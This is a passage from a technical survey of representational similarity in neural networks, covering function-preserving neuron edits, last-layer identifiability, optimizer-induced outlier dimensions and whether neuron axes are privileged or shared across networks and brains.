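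Chance in the shuffling does not explain the result. Repeating the analysis with a new random seed and no rotation changed 74 of 1,200 component counts and none of the 1,200 decisions. The procedure's standardization of neurons does not explain it either. Karasan repeated the count without standardization, which made the variances of the real components identical before and after rotation, and 1,141 of 1,200 counts still changed.

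A better way of shuffling would not help for RMSNorm models. Karasan proves that no reference procedure built from the activations alone can keep each neuron's distribution of values, rotate along with the data, and alter the correlations between neurons. Two replacement scores drop the neuron-by-neuron reference and depend only on inner products between activations. They changed by less than one ten-millionth under rotation and separated texts with and without evidence about as well as the original score, which is based on parallel analysis. Their median AUROC, the probability of ranking a text with evidence above one without it, was 0.697 and 0.712, against 0.703 for the original.

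## Do networks that compute the same function have the same representational geometry?

The coordinate changes described so far keep the number of neurons the same, but some edits add or remove neurons without changing the function the network computes. Suppose we add a neuron whose outgoing weights are all zero. The next layer receives the same weighted sums as before, so the network's output stays the same on every input. But the new neuron still responds to the inputs, and its responses affect the layer's similarity scores.

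Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, study how such edits change the Gram matrix of networks with one hidden layer. They find that two networks that compute the same function can have almost unrelated geometries, and that two that compute different functions can have almost the same geometry.

### A silent neuron in an XOR network

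The XOR task has two inputs, each −1 or 1. The output should be positive if the inputs differ and negative if they match. Theiss and colleagues trained 1,000 networks with two ReLU neurons on this task, and the 296 that reached almost zero loss fell into six types. In three types the output depends only on the difference between the inputs, and in the other three only on their sum. Both kinds classify the four possible input pairs the same way, but they compute different functions on the rest of the plane.

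The neurons of one difference network, with weights rescaled to give round numbers, compute

h₁ = ReLU((x₂ − x₁)/2) and h₂ = ReLU((x₂ − x₁)/2 + 1),

and its output is 2h₁ − h₂ + ½. We add a silent neuron, h₃ = ReLU((x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1), with an outgoing weight of zero.

| Input (x₁, x₂) | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ (silent) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, −1) | 0 | 1 | 0 | −½ |
| (1, −1) | 0 | 0 | 1 | ½ |
| (−1, 1) | 1 | 2 | 1 | ½ |
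| (1, 1) | 0 | 1 | 2 | −½ |

The input (1, −1) activates neither of the original neurons, so without the silent neuron its inner product with every other input is 0. Adding the silent neuron raises the inner product of (1, −1) with (−1, 1) to 1 and with (1, 1) to 2. Scaling the silent neuron's incoming weights and bias by any positive factor scales its activations by the same factor and leaves the output unchanged.

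The silent neuron is copied from a sum network, whose output is h₃ − 2ReLU((x₁ + x₂)/2) − ½. The next table compares the enlarged network with the original difference network and this sum network. The last column uses the score of Theiss and colleagues, the correlation between the entries above the diagonal in the two Gram matrices, without centering.

| Scale of the silent neuron | CKA with the original | CKA with the sum network | Gram correlation with the sum network |
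|---|---|---|---|
| absent | 1 | 0.01 | −0.03 |
| 1 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| 3 | 0.14 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

By CKA, the enlarged network at scale 3 is very different from a network with exactly the same function and almost identical to one with a different function. This shows only that such a result is possible, since we chose the silent neuron to cause it. How often training produces neurons with large activations and little influence on the output is an empirical question.

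### Adding, duplicating and scaling

Theiss and colleagues catalogue the function-preserving edits known from earlier work. Some affect a single neuron, such as positive rescaling in a ReLU layer. Others involve several neurons with the same incoming weights, whose outgoing weights sum either to zero or to those of the one neuron they replace. In ReLU layers, pairs of neurons with opposite pre-activations can also contribute a linear function, because ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z, and other neurons can cancel that function. Apart from reordering columns of the activation matrix, all these edits only add, duplicate or rescale columns, or reverse one of these steps.

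Since each neuron adds its own term to the Gram matrix, we can write it as

XXᵀ = Σₖ γₖ vₖvₖᵀ,

where the vₖ are the distinct response profiles in the layer and γₖ reflects how many copies of a profile there are and how large they are. In a ReLU layer, every γₖ can take any positive value without a change of function. A GELU layer has no exact rescaling symmetry, but duplication still works there. Two copies of a neuron that share its outgoing weights count twice in the Gram matrix, exactly as if its activations had grown by a factor of √2.

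The function does determine some of the profiles. A ReLU neuron switches on at a boundary in input space, where its pre-activation is zero, and the network's output can have a crease there. The size and direction of the crease depend on

β = Σⱼ ‖wⱼ‖ aⱼ,

where the sum runs over all neurons with that boundary, wⱼ contains a neuron's incoming weights and bias, and aⱼ its outgoing weights. None of the edits in the catalogue changes β. If β is not zero, every equivalent network needs at least one neuron with that boundary. Theiss and colleagues call the contribution of these neurons to the Gram matrix essential and the remainder auxiliary. In the XOR example, h₁ and h₂ supply the essential part and h₃ the auxiliary part.

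The geometry of the essential part can also vary, because its weights γₖ remain free and a neuron may be active on either side of its boundary if other neurons compensate for the difference.

### How far the similarity can move

Researchers often compare a network with a fixed reference, such as a Gram matrix from brain recordings. Theiss and colleagues ask what range of correlations with the reference a ReLU network could reach without changing its function. This range widens with every added neuron until it reaches a limit at a finite width. The limit depends on the activation function, the inputs and the reference, but not on what the network computes. Given enough neurons, networks that compute entirely different functions therefore have the same range of possible correlations.

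If no input is a weighted average of the others, with negative weights allowed, the range runs from −1 to 1, although a network may only get arbitrarily close to the ends. Images usually meet this condition if there is at most one more image than there are pixels. For P inputs, P(P − 1)/2 − 1 neurons beyond the minimum width are enough. For 100 images, that is 4,949 extra neurons, which is a lot for a small network but not unreasonable. Far fewer are enough if the reference is a network with the same activation function, because its neurons can be copied in as silent ones. The upper limit is then always 1.

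Other inputs can restrict the range of possible correlations. One example uses the inputs −1, 0 and 1, and a reference in which the two outer inputs have an inner product of 1 and the middle one has an inner product of 0 with both. If a ReLU neuron is active on both outer inputs, its activation on the middle input is the average of its activations on those two. The inner product of the outer inputs therefore can't exceed the average of the other two inner products, so no ReLU network of any width correlates positively with this reference.

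### When the smallest weights fix the geometry

Training favors some networks over others that compute the same function. For example, it might favor those with the smallest sum of squared weights and biases. A neuron's contribution to a crease depends on the product of its incoming norm ‖w‖ and outgoing norm ‖a‖. For a given product, ‖w‖² + ‖a‖² is smallest when the two norms are equal. Silent neurons add to the sum without changing the function, so minimizing the sum removes them.

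Theiss and colleagues prove that the auxiliary part then disappears and that each boundary enters the Gram matrix with total weight ‖β‖, so the geometry reflects how much each boundary matters to the output. This also resolves the complaint that CKA responds to arbitrary rescaling of ReLU neurons, since their scales are no longer arbitrary under this rule.

The result has two conditions. First, the neurons at the essential boundaries must be able to reproduce the whole function by themselves, including any linear part. A ReLU network that computes x as ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) fails this condition because its two creases cancel, leaving no essential boundary. Second, there must be only one way to divide each boundary's weight between neurons active on one side and neurons active on the other. For ReLU, the division is unique if the matrices βwᵀ, one per essential boundary, are linearly independent,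 where w is a unit vector for the boundary's incoming weights and bias. When both conditions hold, the Gram matrix is the same at every sufficient width. All six types of XOR solution meet both conditions.

The rule comes from earlier work on linear networks. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) worked out every pair of weight matrices that minimizes the training error in networks of the form y = W₂W₁x. Without further constraints, the hidden representations are almost arbitrary. In one example, the items' activations in the hidden layer trace the shape of an elephant, and the outputs are still correct.

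Theiss and colleagues describe this result as a double dissociation, because networks can compute the same function with different representations, or different functions with the same representations. Invertible linear maps do not account for all of the dissociation, because the hidden layer can also carry input directions that the output ignores. This changes the rank of the activation matrix, which an invertible linear map cannot do.

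The training data determine the Gram matrix among the solutions with the smallest weights. They also determine it among the solutions that minimize the squared hidden activations plus the squared outgoing weights. But the two criteria generally give different Gram matrices, so two networks that compute the same function can have different representational geometry if they satisfy different criteria.

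Braun and colleagues also asked what might favour such solutions. Noise in the weights constrains the hidden layer, because large outgoing weights amplify errors in W₁ and large hidden activations amplify errors in W₂. With this noise, the expected loss is lowest exactly where the sum of squared activations and squared outgoing weights is smallest. Input noise and accuracy on new data do not constrain the hidden layer. Input noise passes through the product W₂W₁, so its effect depends only on the function the network computes.

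A similar pattern appeared in ReLU networks trained to recognize handwritten digits. Adding silent neurons, duplicating neurons or rescaling them did not change the function, but the altered networks lost accuracy faster under weight noise. Duplication did the least harm because the noise in the copies partly averages out. Robustness to weight noise is thus one reason to expect separate networks to have similar geometries, but this robustness depends on how the networks implement the function.

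### Why no group covers these changes

Intertwiner groups contain only invertible changes at a fixed width, so they leave out adding, removing and merging neurons, even when these steps preserve the network's function. Each change in a transformation group must apply to every activation matrix of a given size and have an inverse that does too. Adding a neuron turns a matrix with N columns into one with N + 1, and merging duplicates requires a matrix that has duplicates. Removing a neuron preserves the function if its outgoing weights are zero, but the activation matrix does not contain those weights.

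Theiss and colleagues therefore define equivalence between whole networks, including their weights. Two networks are equivalent if a finite sequence of edits from the catalogue turns one into the other. This relation sorts networks of all widths into classes, and it is wider than any group that similarity measures use. It may still be too narrow, since they do not claim their catalogue contains every function-preserving change, and deeper networks can have others.

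A measure based only on activations can't be useful if it ignores both permutations of neurons and the addition of silent neurons, whose outgoing weights are zero. Let X and Y be the activations of two networks with the same activation function on the same inputs. If we add the second network's neurons to the first as silent neurons, the layer has the columns of X and Y together. If we add the first network's neurons to the second, we get the same columns in another order. Such a measure must therefore treat X and Y as identical, whatever the two networks compute. Apart from the order of their neurons, the enlarged networks differ only in their outgoing weights, so a measure of function must use those weights or the outputs.

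### What equal outputs imply for the last layer

Outputs constrain the last hidden layer much more strongly in models that choose among many labels. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, consider models that assign a label y the probability

p(y | x) = exp(f(x)ᵀg(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)ᵀg(y′)),

where f(x) is the last-layer representation of the input, g(y) is a vector for the label, and the sum runs over all labels y′. Language models such as GPT-2 have this form, with the possible next tokens as labels.

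Suppose a second model, with f′ and g′, gives the same probabilities on every input. For any two labels a and b, the ratio of their probabilities is then the same in both models. The denominators cancel, and taking logarithms gives

(g(a) − g(b))ᵀf(x) = (g′(a) − g′(b))ᵀf′(x).

If the representations have M dimensions, we can take M pairs of labels and make their difference vectors the columns of matrices L and L′. Then Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x). If both matrices are invertible, f′(x) = (L′ᵀ)⁻¹Lᵀf(x), so one invertible linear map relates the two representations on all inputs.

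The requirement that L and L′ be invertible is called the diversity condition, and it needs at least M + 1 labels. The XOR example does not contradict the theorem because it violates this condition: a silent neuron has a zero in every label vector, which gives L a row of zeros. The smallest GPT-2 has 768 dimensions and about 50,000 tokens, so it can easily satisfy the condition. The theorem implies that the representations of networks with equal outputs can differ only by an invertible linear map, but not that an architecture can realize every such map.

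Roeder and colleagues compared four sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences, using CCA on the leading principal components. The models' last layers were much more similar to each other than three earlier layers were. This fits the theorem but does not test it directly, because the four models have different widths and produce different outputs.

### Why nearly equal outputs are not enough

Separately trained models almost never have exactly equal outputs. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) prove in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that a small Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two models' outputs, a standard measure of how much probability distributions differ, does not guarantee similar last layers.

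The construction starts from a model in which the inputs for each label form a cluster near that label's vector. A second model has the same clusters and label vectors in a different arrangement, so different labels are neighbours. No linear map turns one arrangement into the other. As the label vectors grow longer, both models become almost certain of the same label for each input. The arrangement affects only the probabilities of the other labels, which approach zero. In a simulation, increasing the vectors' length from 3 to 18 reduced the divergence between the models' outputs from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the mean CCA correlation between their representations stayed at or below 0.001.

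Nielsen and colleagues also trained image classifiers with a two-dimensional last layer. In one model, the truck cluster lay between those for automobiles and ships, and in another it lay between those for automobiles and horses. The two models had test losses of 1.19 and 1.18, and the mean CCA correlation between their representations was 0.55. However, the KL divergence between the models was about 1.1, so their output distributions differed. The pair therefore shows that equally good models can differ in representation, which is a weaker claim than the theorem's. Two dimensions also leave unusually little room to arrange ten clusters.

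*Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) shows that a stricter comparison of outputs does give a guarantee. This comparison uses the logits, the scores f(x)ᵀg(y) before they become probabilities. If the mean squared difference between two models' logits is small enough, their last layers must be close to linearly related. A small KL divergence implies a small logit difference only if no probability is close to zero. If every probability is at least τ, the mean squared logit difference is at most 4(log τ)²/τ times the divergence. With 50,000 tokens, τ can't exceed 1/50,000, so this factor is at least 23 million, which makes the bound useless in practice.

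This matters when a small model learns to imitate a large one, because the usual training objective is the KL divergence. In experiments on synthetic data and images, students trained to match the logits had last layers more similar to the teacher's. All these guarantees concern the last layer, and comparable results for intermediate layers remain an open problem.

### Measuring function or implementation

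A researcher therefore has to choose between a measure that depends only on function and one that also depends on implementation. The most direct way to compare function alone is to compare outputs, and some differences that are clear in the logits are barely visible in the probabilities. In the last layer, under the diversity condition, one can also compare representations up to an invertible linear map. In other hidden layers, activations alone are not enough to compare function.

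Karasan treats invariance to function-preserving changes of coordinates as necessary for a statistic about a model's function. Silent neurons also show that this invariance is not sufficient, because a silent neuron can change a score built from inner products even though rotations don't.

CKA and the Procrustes distance depend on how a network implements its function as well as on the function itself. This makes them useful for studying what training produces or how a network will respond to noise in its weights. However, neither a low nor a high similarity score establishes whether two networks compute the same function.

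The distinction also affects how to explain similar representations in separately trained networks. One proposal is that hard tasks have few solutions, so networks that solve them must resemble one another. Theiss and colleagues object that this need not hold if networks grow along with their tasks, because spare neurons still allow many implementations. If such networks still have similar geometries, part of the explanation must be how training selects among weights that compute the same function.

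## Do individual neurons have a special status?

Training selects among weights that compute the same function, and this may affect what single neurons respond to. A measure that ignores all rotations, such as CKA, would miss this effect. The choice between ignoring only permutations and ignoring all rotations depends on whether the neuron axes are more than arbitrary coordinates.

A privileged basis is a set of axes that the architecture or the training singles out. The nonlinearity can single out the neuron axes because it acts on each neuron separately, and the optimizer can do so because it adjusts each weight separately. Separately trained networks may also learn similar responses along their neuron axes, and researchers can observe this without knowing the cause.

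### Axes that the nonlinearity singles out

Godfrey and colleagues prove that the symmetries of a ReLU layer determine its neuron axes. A neuron's ray is the half-line on which that neuron is positive and all others are zero. The ReLU group (permutations with positive rescaling) contains exactly the invertible linear maps that send the set of neuron rays to itself. Conversely, if every map in the group sends some finite set of rays to itself, each of those rays lies along a neuron axis, in the positive or negative direction.

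For example, with two neurons, doubling the second neuron's activation moves the ray through (1, 1) to the ray through (1, 2), then to (1, 4), (1, 8) and so on. Any set of rays that contains the first ray and is preserved by the group must therefore be infinite. Only rays with a single nonzero coordinate avoid this. The orthogonal group preserves no finite set of rays, so it singles out no axes.

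This theorem describes the allowed transformations but implies nothing about what neurons respond to. To test whether the two are connected, Godfrey and colleagues used network dissection, which compares neurons with human concepts using images in which people have labelled the pixels that show particular colours, textures, objects and scenes. For each neuron, the method marks the image regions where the activation is in its top 0.5%. If the overlap between these regions and a concept's pixels exceeds 4% of their combined area, the neuron counts as a detector for that concept.

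They applied the method to image classifiers while gradually rotating a layer's activations away from the neuron axes. In a standard ResNet-50, which applies a ReLU after each residual block, the number of interpretable units fell with rotation, as Bau and colleagues had found for AlexNet in 2017. The number stayed the same in a ResNet-50 trained without that ReLU, and rose in ConvNeXt, a newer network that also has no activation function at that point.

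ConvNeXt differs from ResNet-50 in other ways, so the modified ResNet-50 gives a cleaner comparison. The modified network still classified 76.1% of test images correctly, so the result is not due to failed training. Both networks without the final ReLU had far fewer interpretable units in any basis, which suggests that the ReLU affects how many directions match a concept as well as where those directions lie.

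*The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) describes a more direct intervention, in which new activation functions singled out a different set of axes from the neuron axes. The trained activations clustered only around the new set, so the nonlinearity can determine which directions become special.

Yamins and Nayebi (2026) prove in *Contravariance Theory* that two separately trained networks must share axes under certain conditions. Suppose a one-to-one affine map turns network A's pre-activations into network B's at one layer, and another does so at the next layer. Each ReLU neuron in A creates a crease in the next layer's pre-activations where its own pre-activation crosses zero. The second map cannot remove this crease, so B must have one for the same inputs. B's creases come from its own neurons, so one of B's neurons must have a pre-activation proportional to that of A's neuron.

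The argument applies only to neurons that the task uses. A neuron is used if the inputs fall on both sides of its boundary and its outgoing weights are not all zero. If solving the task requires at least m used neurons in a layer of width d, at least a fraction m/d of A's neurons in that layer have a match in B. For example, if the task requires 50 used neurons in a layer of 200, the argument guarantees matches for only a quarter of A's neurons in that layer. For networks with no spare neurons, Yamins and Nayebi also prove that a linear match at the final layer implies linear matches at all earlier layers, and therefore matching neurons in those layers.

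The theory gives weaker guarantees when networks have spare neurons and match only approximately, as large networks usually do. The theorem also counts two ReLU neurons as matched if they are active on opposite sides of the same boundary. Such neurons have different activations, so a matching score computed after the ReLU can miss the pair.

### Outlier dimensions in the residual stream

No activation function acts on single coordinates of a transformer's residual stream. Rotating the stream along with the neighbouring weights leaves the model's output unchanged, so one would expect the stream's axes to be arbitrary. A feature that points in a random direction contributes only about 1/√d of its size to each of the d coordinates.

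Tim Dettmers found that a few coordinates in large transformers take values up to 20 times larger than those of any other coordinate. Elhage and colleagues reproduced these outlier dimensions in a model with 200 million parameters. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 residual coordinates exceeded an absolute value of 6 at least once in a test batch.

To avoid relying on a threshold, they used kurtosis, the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean divided by the square of the variance. They computed it across the coordinates of each token's residual vector and averaged over many tokens. A large kurtosis means a few coordinates are much larger than the rest.

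If the axes are arbitrary, the kurtosis should be 3. Sampling every coordinate from the same normal distribution and rescaling the result gives a random direction in a high-dimensional space. If every feature has such a direction, the residual vector is a sum of these vectors, so its coordinates are also normally distributed, with a kurtosis of 3. A value above 3 indicates special axes, but a value of 3 does not rule them out, because the features' own activations could be normally distributed.

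Suppose 1,279 coordinates follow a standard normal distribution and one more coordinate is 20. The kurtosis is about 74. A rotation that spreads the outlier evenly adds only about 0.56 to each coordinate and brings the kurtosis back to about 3. Elhage and colleagues found a similar pattern in the trained model, where kurtosis was far above 3 before a random rotation of the activations and almost exactly 3 after it.

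### Testing the optimizer

LayerNorm was one possible cause of the outliers, but the model with single-gain RMSNorm had outliers at least as strong. Rounding error did not break that model's rotation symmetry after training, but it could still have favoured the axes during training. Elhage and colleagues tested this by training two models with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the layers. One model used the same rotation everywhere, and the other used a different one for each read from or write to the stream.

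Both models performed as well as the original, and the kurtosis of their residual streams was almost exactly 3. In the model with a shared rotation, the outliers reappeared after the rotation converted the activations to the coordinates in which the layers compute. With independent rotations, only a small effect remained, mostly in early layers. The outliers therefore depend mainly on many layers using the same coordinates. Rounding error is an unlikely cause, since using several unrelated sets of coordinates did not hurt performance.

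The remaining explanation was Adam, the usual optimizer for transformers. Adam keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient, and divides the first average by the square root of the second. If the gradient for two weights is (3, 4) at the first step, Adam changes both by the same amount. In rotated coordinates where the same gradient is (5, 0), it changes only the first weight. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) without such scaling moves along the gradient in both cases. Elhage and colleagues considered this explanation provisional because they had ruled out alternatives but had not tested another optimizer.

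In *From Attention to Activation*, Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) ran that test on GPT-2 models with about 130 million parameters. They also built OrthoAdam, which rotates the gradients with fixed random matrices, applies Adam's averaging and scaling in the rotated coordinates, and rotates the resulting step back. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better. Unless otherwise noted in the table, the models use a normalization with one gain and a modified softmax that lets an attention head give little weight to every token.

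| Training | Perplexity | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 26.6 | 140 |
| RMSProp, which scales each weight's gradient like Adam | 27.4 | 70.5 |
| SGD with momentum, trained 8 times longer | 25.3 | 5.0 |
| SGD without momentum, trained 8 times longer | 33.4 | 3.2 |
| OrthoAdam | 26.8 | 3.0 |
| OrthoAdam, ordinary softmax | 27.3 | 323 |
| OrthoAdam, one gain per coordinate | 26.7 | 381 |
| OrthoAdam, LayerNorm | 26.6 | 188 |

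The first five rows strongly support Elhage and colleagues' suspicion, but the last three show that changing the optimizer alone is not enough. The effect of separate gains is easier to explain than that of ordinary softmax, because the gains single out coordinates directly, while softmax acts across tokens and singles out no residual axis. In longer training runs with OrthoAdam and ordinary softmax, most of the remaining outliers were at the first token, where kurtosis averaged 446, compared with 20 at later tokens.

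He, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, attribute extreme outliers to an interaction between normalization layers and optimizers that scale each weight separately. Their version of kurtosis compares the typical sizes of neurons and equals 1 when all sizes are the same. In a model with 125 million parameters, replacing Adam with SOAP, which runs Adam in coordinates derived from the gradients, lowered this kurtosis from 61.4 to 5.1, and perplexity improved from 15.40 to 14.80.

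They also prevented most outliers while keeping Adam, by removing the usual normalization layers, reducing the size of each layer's contribution to the residual stream, and adding a separate control on attention. At 7 billion parameters, the resulting model had a peak kurtosis below 10, compared with over 600 for the standard design, at about the same loss. Elhage and colleagues replaced one normalization layer with another, so they could not have observed this effect.

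More recent work on image encoders suggests that outliers grow with training. *S2D* (Chavan, Lele and colleagues, 2026) reports larger outliers in SigLIP than in CLIP, and still larger ones in SigLIP2, which was trained more extensively. The models also differ in other ways, so this is not a controlled test of training length. *S2D* traces the outliers to the largest singular values of the weight matrices, which limit how much a layer can amplify its input. But rotating a layer's output leaves the singular values unchanged, so they can explain how large the activations become but not why the large values lie along single axes.

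### Does performance depend on special axes?

The evidence suggests that individual neurons have no special status in the residual stream. The models with random rotations matched the original's loss. In a model with 1.4 billion parameters, Kaul and colleagues used OrthoAdam and the modified softmax to reduce kurtosis at tokens after the first from 352 to 3.0, while perplexity went from 13.4 to 13.3.

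Adam's speed depends on the coordinates of the weights. In *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions*, Maes, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained networks with Adam running in rotated weight coordinates. A random rotation of all the weights together slowed the training of GPT-2 by 16% and of an image transformer by 96%. Such a rotation mixes weights from different layers, whereas rotating activations never does. Rotations that mixed each weight only with others leading into the same neuron did not slow training. Rotating the coordinates of the stream that a layer reads from mixes the layer's weights in this same way, so the finding is consistent with the results of Elhage and colleagues.

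Maes and colleagues also found that GPT-2 trained faster in some coordinates rotated using the singular value decomposition of the gradients than in the standard coordinates. Adam therefore works better in some coordinates than in others, but the standard ones are not the best.

Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025) report in *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks* that special axes help in layers with a nonlinearity. They trained 180 image classifiers on CIFAR-10 while making one layer either more or less similar to the same layer of a reference network. For every layer, the networks trained for similarity were more accurate, and the gap was wider for deeper layers. However, the soft matching score they used depends on the distances between input representations as well as on the neuron axes. Training to lower the score may have damaged that geometry,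 so the experiment does not isolate the benefit of the axes.

### Do separately trained networks learn the same axes?

An optimizer could make the axes special in each network without making them correspond across networks. Khosla and Williams distinguish two hypotheses. Under the convergent basis hypothesis, networks trained from different starting weights develop neurons with similar responses. Under the arbitrary basis hypothesis, the networks may develop similar geometries, but each network's axes are arbitrarily rotated relative to those of the others.

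They tested the hypotheses by rotating one network's activations in small steps. After drawing a random rotation Q, they computed its fractional powers

Q^α = exp(α log Q), with α from 0 to 1,

where exp and log are the matrix exponential and logarithm. At α = 0 the activations keep their original axes, and at α = 1 they have the full random rotation. CKA stays the same throughout. Under the arbitrary basis hypothesis, the soft matching score with a second network should not change systematically either, since the original axes are no better aligned with that network than random ones.

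The score instead fell gradually as α increased, in both early and late layers. This happened for two ResNet20 networks with different random seeds, for ResNet20 compared with VGG16, and for networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The result supports the convergent basis hypothesis, though it does not show that neurons match one to one. The networks' ReLU nonlinearity is a plausible cause.

de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, extended the test to 12 language models from six families. They paired each target unit with its most correlated unit in the other model, ignoring the sign, and then measured the correlation on sentences they had not used for pairing. Like semi-matching, this score favours wide layers. But a layer and its rotated copy have the same width, so this does not explain the difference between them.

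| Comparison | Original axes | Random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M with other language models | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Models with brain responses to 384 sentences | 0.065 | 0.054 |
| Models with brain responses to 243 sentences | 0.071 | 0.052 |

The original axes gave a higher score than rotated axes in all 12 pairs of models, by 0.021 on average (95% confidence interval 0.016 to 0.027). Every pair included Pythia-160M, so these are not 12 independent tests. A second Pythia-160M, trained from another seed, scored 0.30, higher than the other models, but rotation reduced its score by a similar amount. The shared axes therefore do not depend on the models having the same architecture.

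In the brain comparison, all 12 models scored lower after rotation for both sets of sentences. The brain data came from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures activity in small blocks of tissue called voxels. Each voxel contains many neurons, so the result concerns the tuning of voxels rather than of single neurons.

de Varda and colleagues also trained a rotation to maximize the matching score, and it almost always beat the original axes. They therefore call the axes partially canonical. In the comparison between models, over 90% of the matching score survived a random rotation, so most of this modest agreement does not depend on the original axes.

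Adam could explain such a result if it pulls features towards the axes in each model separately. Two models that learn similar features would then have more similar units, even if neither model's computation required those axes. Repeating the test on models trained with OrthoAdam would show how much of the agreement depends on the optimizer.

Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) report in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks* that axes are consistent between individual brains, between networks with different architectures and training objectives, and between brains and networks trained on the same kind of input. They also report that these axes reduce the number of active neurons and the resources needed for connections to later neurons. These savings could explain why brains have special axes even though they do not train with Adam.

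### Reproducible axes need not be meaningful

A critic could accept all these results and still cite outlier dimensions as a reason to doubt that single neurons are worth studying. Kaul and colleagues found that the same coordinates have extreme values whatever the input, and suspect that they are by-products of the optimizer and represent no meaningful feature. Khosla and Williams likewise acknowledge that most hidden neurons have no apparent meaning, although networks need them to perform well.

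de Varda and colleagues therefore separate convergence from content. Convergence means that an axis recurs in independent systems, which one can test without deciding what it represents. Content means that an axis corresponds to an interpretable property, which requires an external standard. They tested content by replacing the second model with linguistic labels and ratings. These covered word forms, grammatical correctness, category relations between words, and people's ratings of words for sensory and emotional qualities. For all five sets of properties, the match tended to weaken as they rotated the model's axes.

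Some reproducible axes therefore carry more interpretable content than random directions. This does not show that each neuron represents one concept, because a neuron can respond to several unrelated properties and still be more selective for one of them than a random combination of neurons would be. It also does not show that neurons are the best units for interpretation.

The objection matters less for similarity measures than for interpretability, because a matching score compares responses regardless of what they mean. Sharing a neuron that nobody can interpret still makes two networks more alike in their tuning. The score is misleading only if a researcher presents a matched neuron as a shared concept without testing what the neuron represents.

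### Choosing between permutations and rotations

When a hidden layer applies a nonlinearity to each neuron separately, the architecture gives a reason to keep the neuron axes. A measure of neuron tuning in such a layer should be invariant to permutations but not to rotations, and for ReLU it should also be invariant to positive rescaling of each neuron. There is evidence that separately trained networks partly share these axes, so a rotation-invariant measure discards real agreement between them.

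Such a measure can also fail to distinguish between models. Khosla and Williams compared four image networks with fMRI responses from three visual pathways in the brain. Linear regression ranked the combinations of network and pathway similarly, but soft matching scored convolutional networks above transformers for the ventral pathway, which supports object recognition. This result matches neuroscientists' expectations, which is only weak evidence that soft matching, the stricter measure, is more accurate.

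A claim about what a model computes in its residual stream should hold under every rotation that the model's normalization allows, so the similarity measure behind it should be invariant to all of those rotations, not just to permutations. Special axes in the stream are still real properties of the trained weights, and researchers need an axis-sensitive measure to study the optimizer or the difficulty of running a model at low precision.

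A direction can also be special without lying along a neuron axis. Guda (2026) organizes the residual stream around the output-weight vector of the model's predicted token. This vector rotates with the rest of the model, so a researcher can study the stream's relation to it without giving up rotation invariance. Guda found angles of about 84 to 87 degrees between this vector and the main directions of variation. Random directions are almost perpendicular in a space with thousands of dimensions, so these angles alone don't show that the vector is special.

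When both geometry and tuning matter, a researcher can report the matching score on the original axes, its average over random rotations, and its value under the best rotation found. The gap between the original and random scores measures how much agreement depends on the neuron axes, and the gap between the original and best scores measures how much a different choice of axes could add. The final scores need to be computed on new inputs, because a rotation in a space with thousands of dimensions has millions of parameters and can easily fit chance patterns in a small sample.

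## How do separately trained networks differ in practice?

An architecture's symmetries determine which changes of coordinates could separate two networks, but not which ones training produces. A researcher can instead study a reference population, such as networks trained from different random seeds or animals of one species, and find the smallest class of maps that accurately turns one member's activity into another's. The similarity measure should then be invariant to that class, so that two systems count as alike if they differ only in the ways that members of the population differ from each other.

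### The inter-animal transform class

*Explanatory models in neuroscience* (Cao and Yamins, 2021) introduced the idea of an inter-animal transform class for judging models of the brain, and *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues, 2025) turned it into a method. The class must predict one subject's responses from another's at least as accurately as any other class does. Among equally accurate classes, it must be the strictest. One class is stricter than another if it is a proper subset of the other, so permutations are stricter than linear maps.

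Accuracy comes first because brains of the same species do not match neuron for neuron. One person's neocortex, for example, can have up to twice as many neurons as another's. Even the best class may not predict responses perfectly, since two stimuli can produce the same response in one animal and different responses in another. Strictness then prevents the researcher from simply choosing the most powerful predictor.

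Thobani and colleagues compare a model with a brain by fitting maps from the class in both directions, as they would between two animals. Some of the fitted maps have no inverse, so the class need not be a group.

### The zippering effect

Thobani and colleagues first tried candidate classes of maps on simulated animals, where they could record every neuron. The simulated animals were copies of AlexNet, an image network that predicts responses in mouse visual cortex well. Each copy was trained from a different seed, which set its starting weights and the order of the training images. They also replaced ReLU with softplus, ln(1 + eᶻ), a smooth curve of similar shape, and added noise like that of real neurons. They fitted each map on responses to 80% of 10,000 images and measured how much of a typical neuron's variance it explained on the rest.

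Ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large weights, did only moderately well on the activations of the middle layers. It did much better on the pre-activations at every layer. The networks are close to linearly related before each activation function, less so after it, and close to linearly related again in the next layer's pre-activations. Thobani and colleagues call this the zippering effect. *Modelling inter-animal variability* (Sagastuy-Brena, Thobani and colleagues, 2022) had earlier found the same advantage for pre-activations in ReLU networks.

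Even when two networks' pre-activations differ only by a rotation, the activation function can discard information from one network that the other keeps. Suppose network A has two neurons with pre-activations z₁ and z₂, and network B's pre-activations are the same two numbers rotated by 45 degrees, so that its first neuron has pre-activation (z₁ − z₂)/√2. Suppose also that A's pre-activations are (1, −1) for one input and (1, −2) for another. After a ReLU, A's activations are (1, 0) for both inputs, but the activation of B's first neuron is 1.41 for the first and 2.12 for the second, so no function of A's activations can predict B's.

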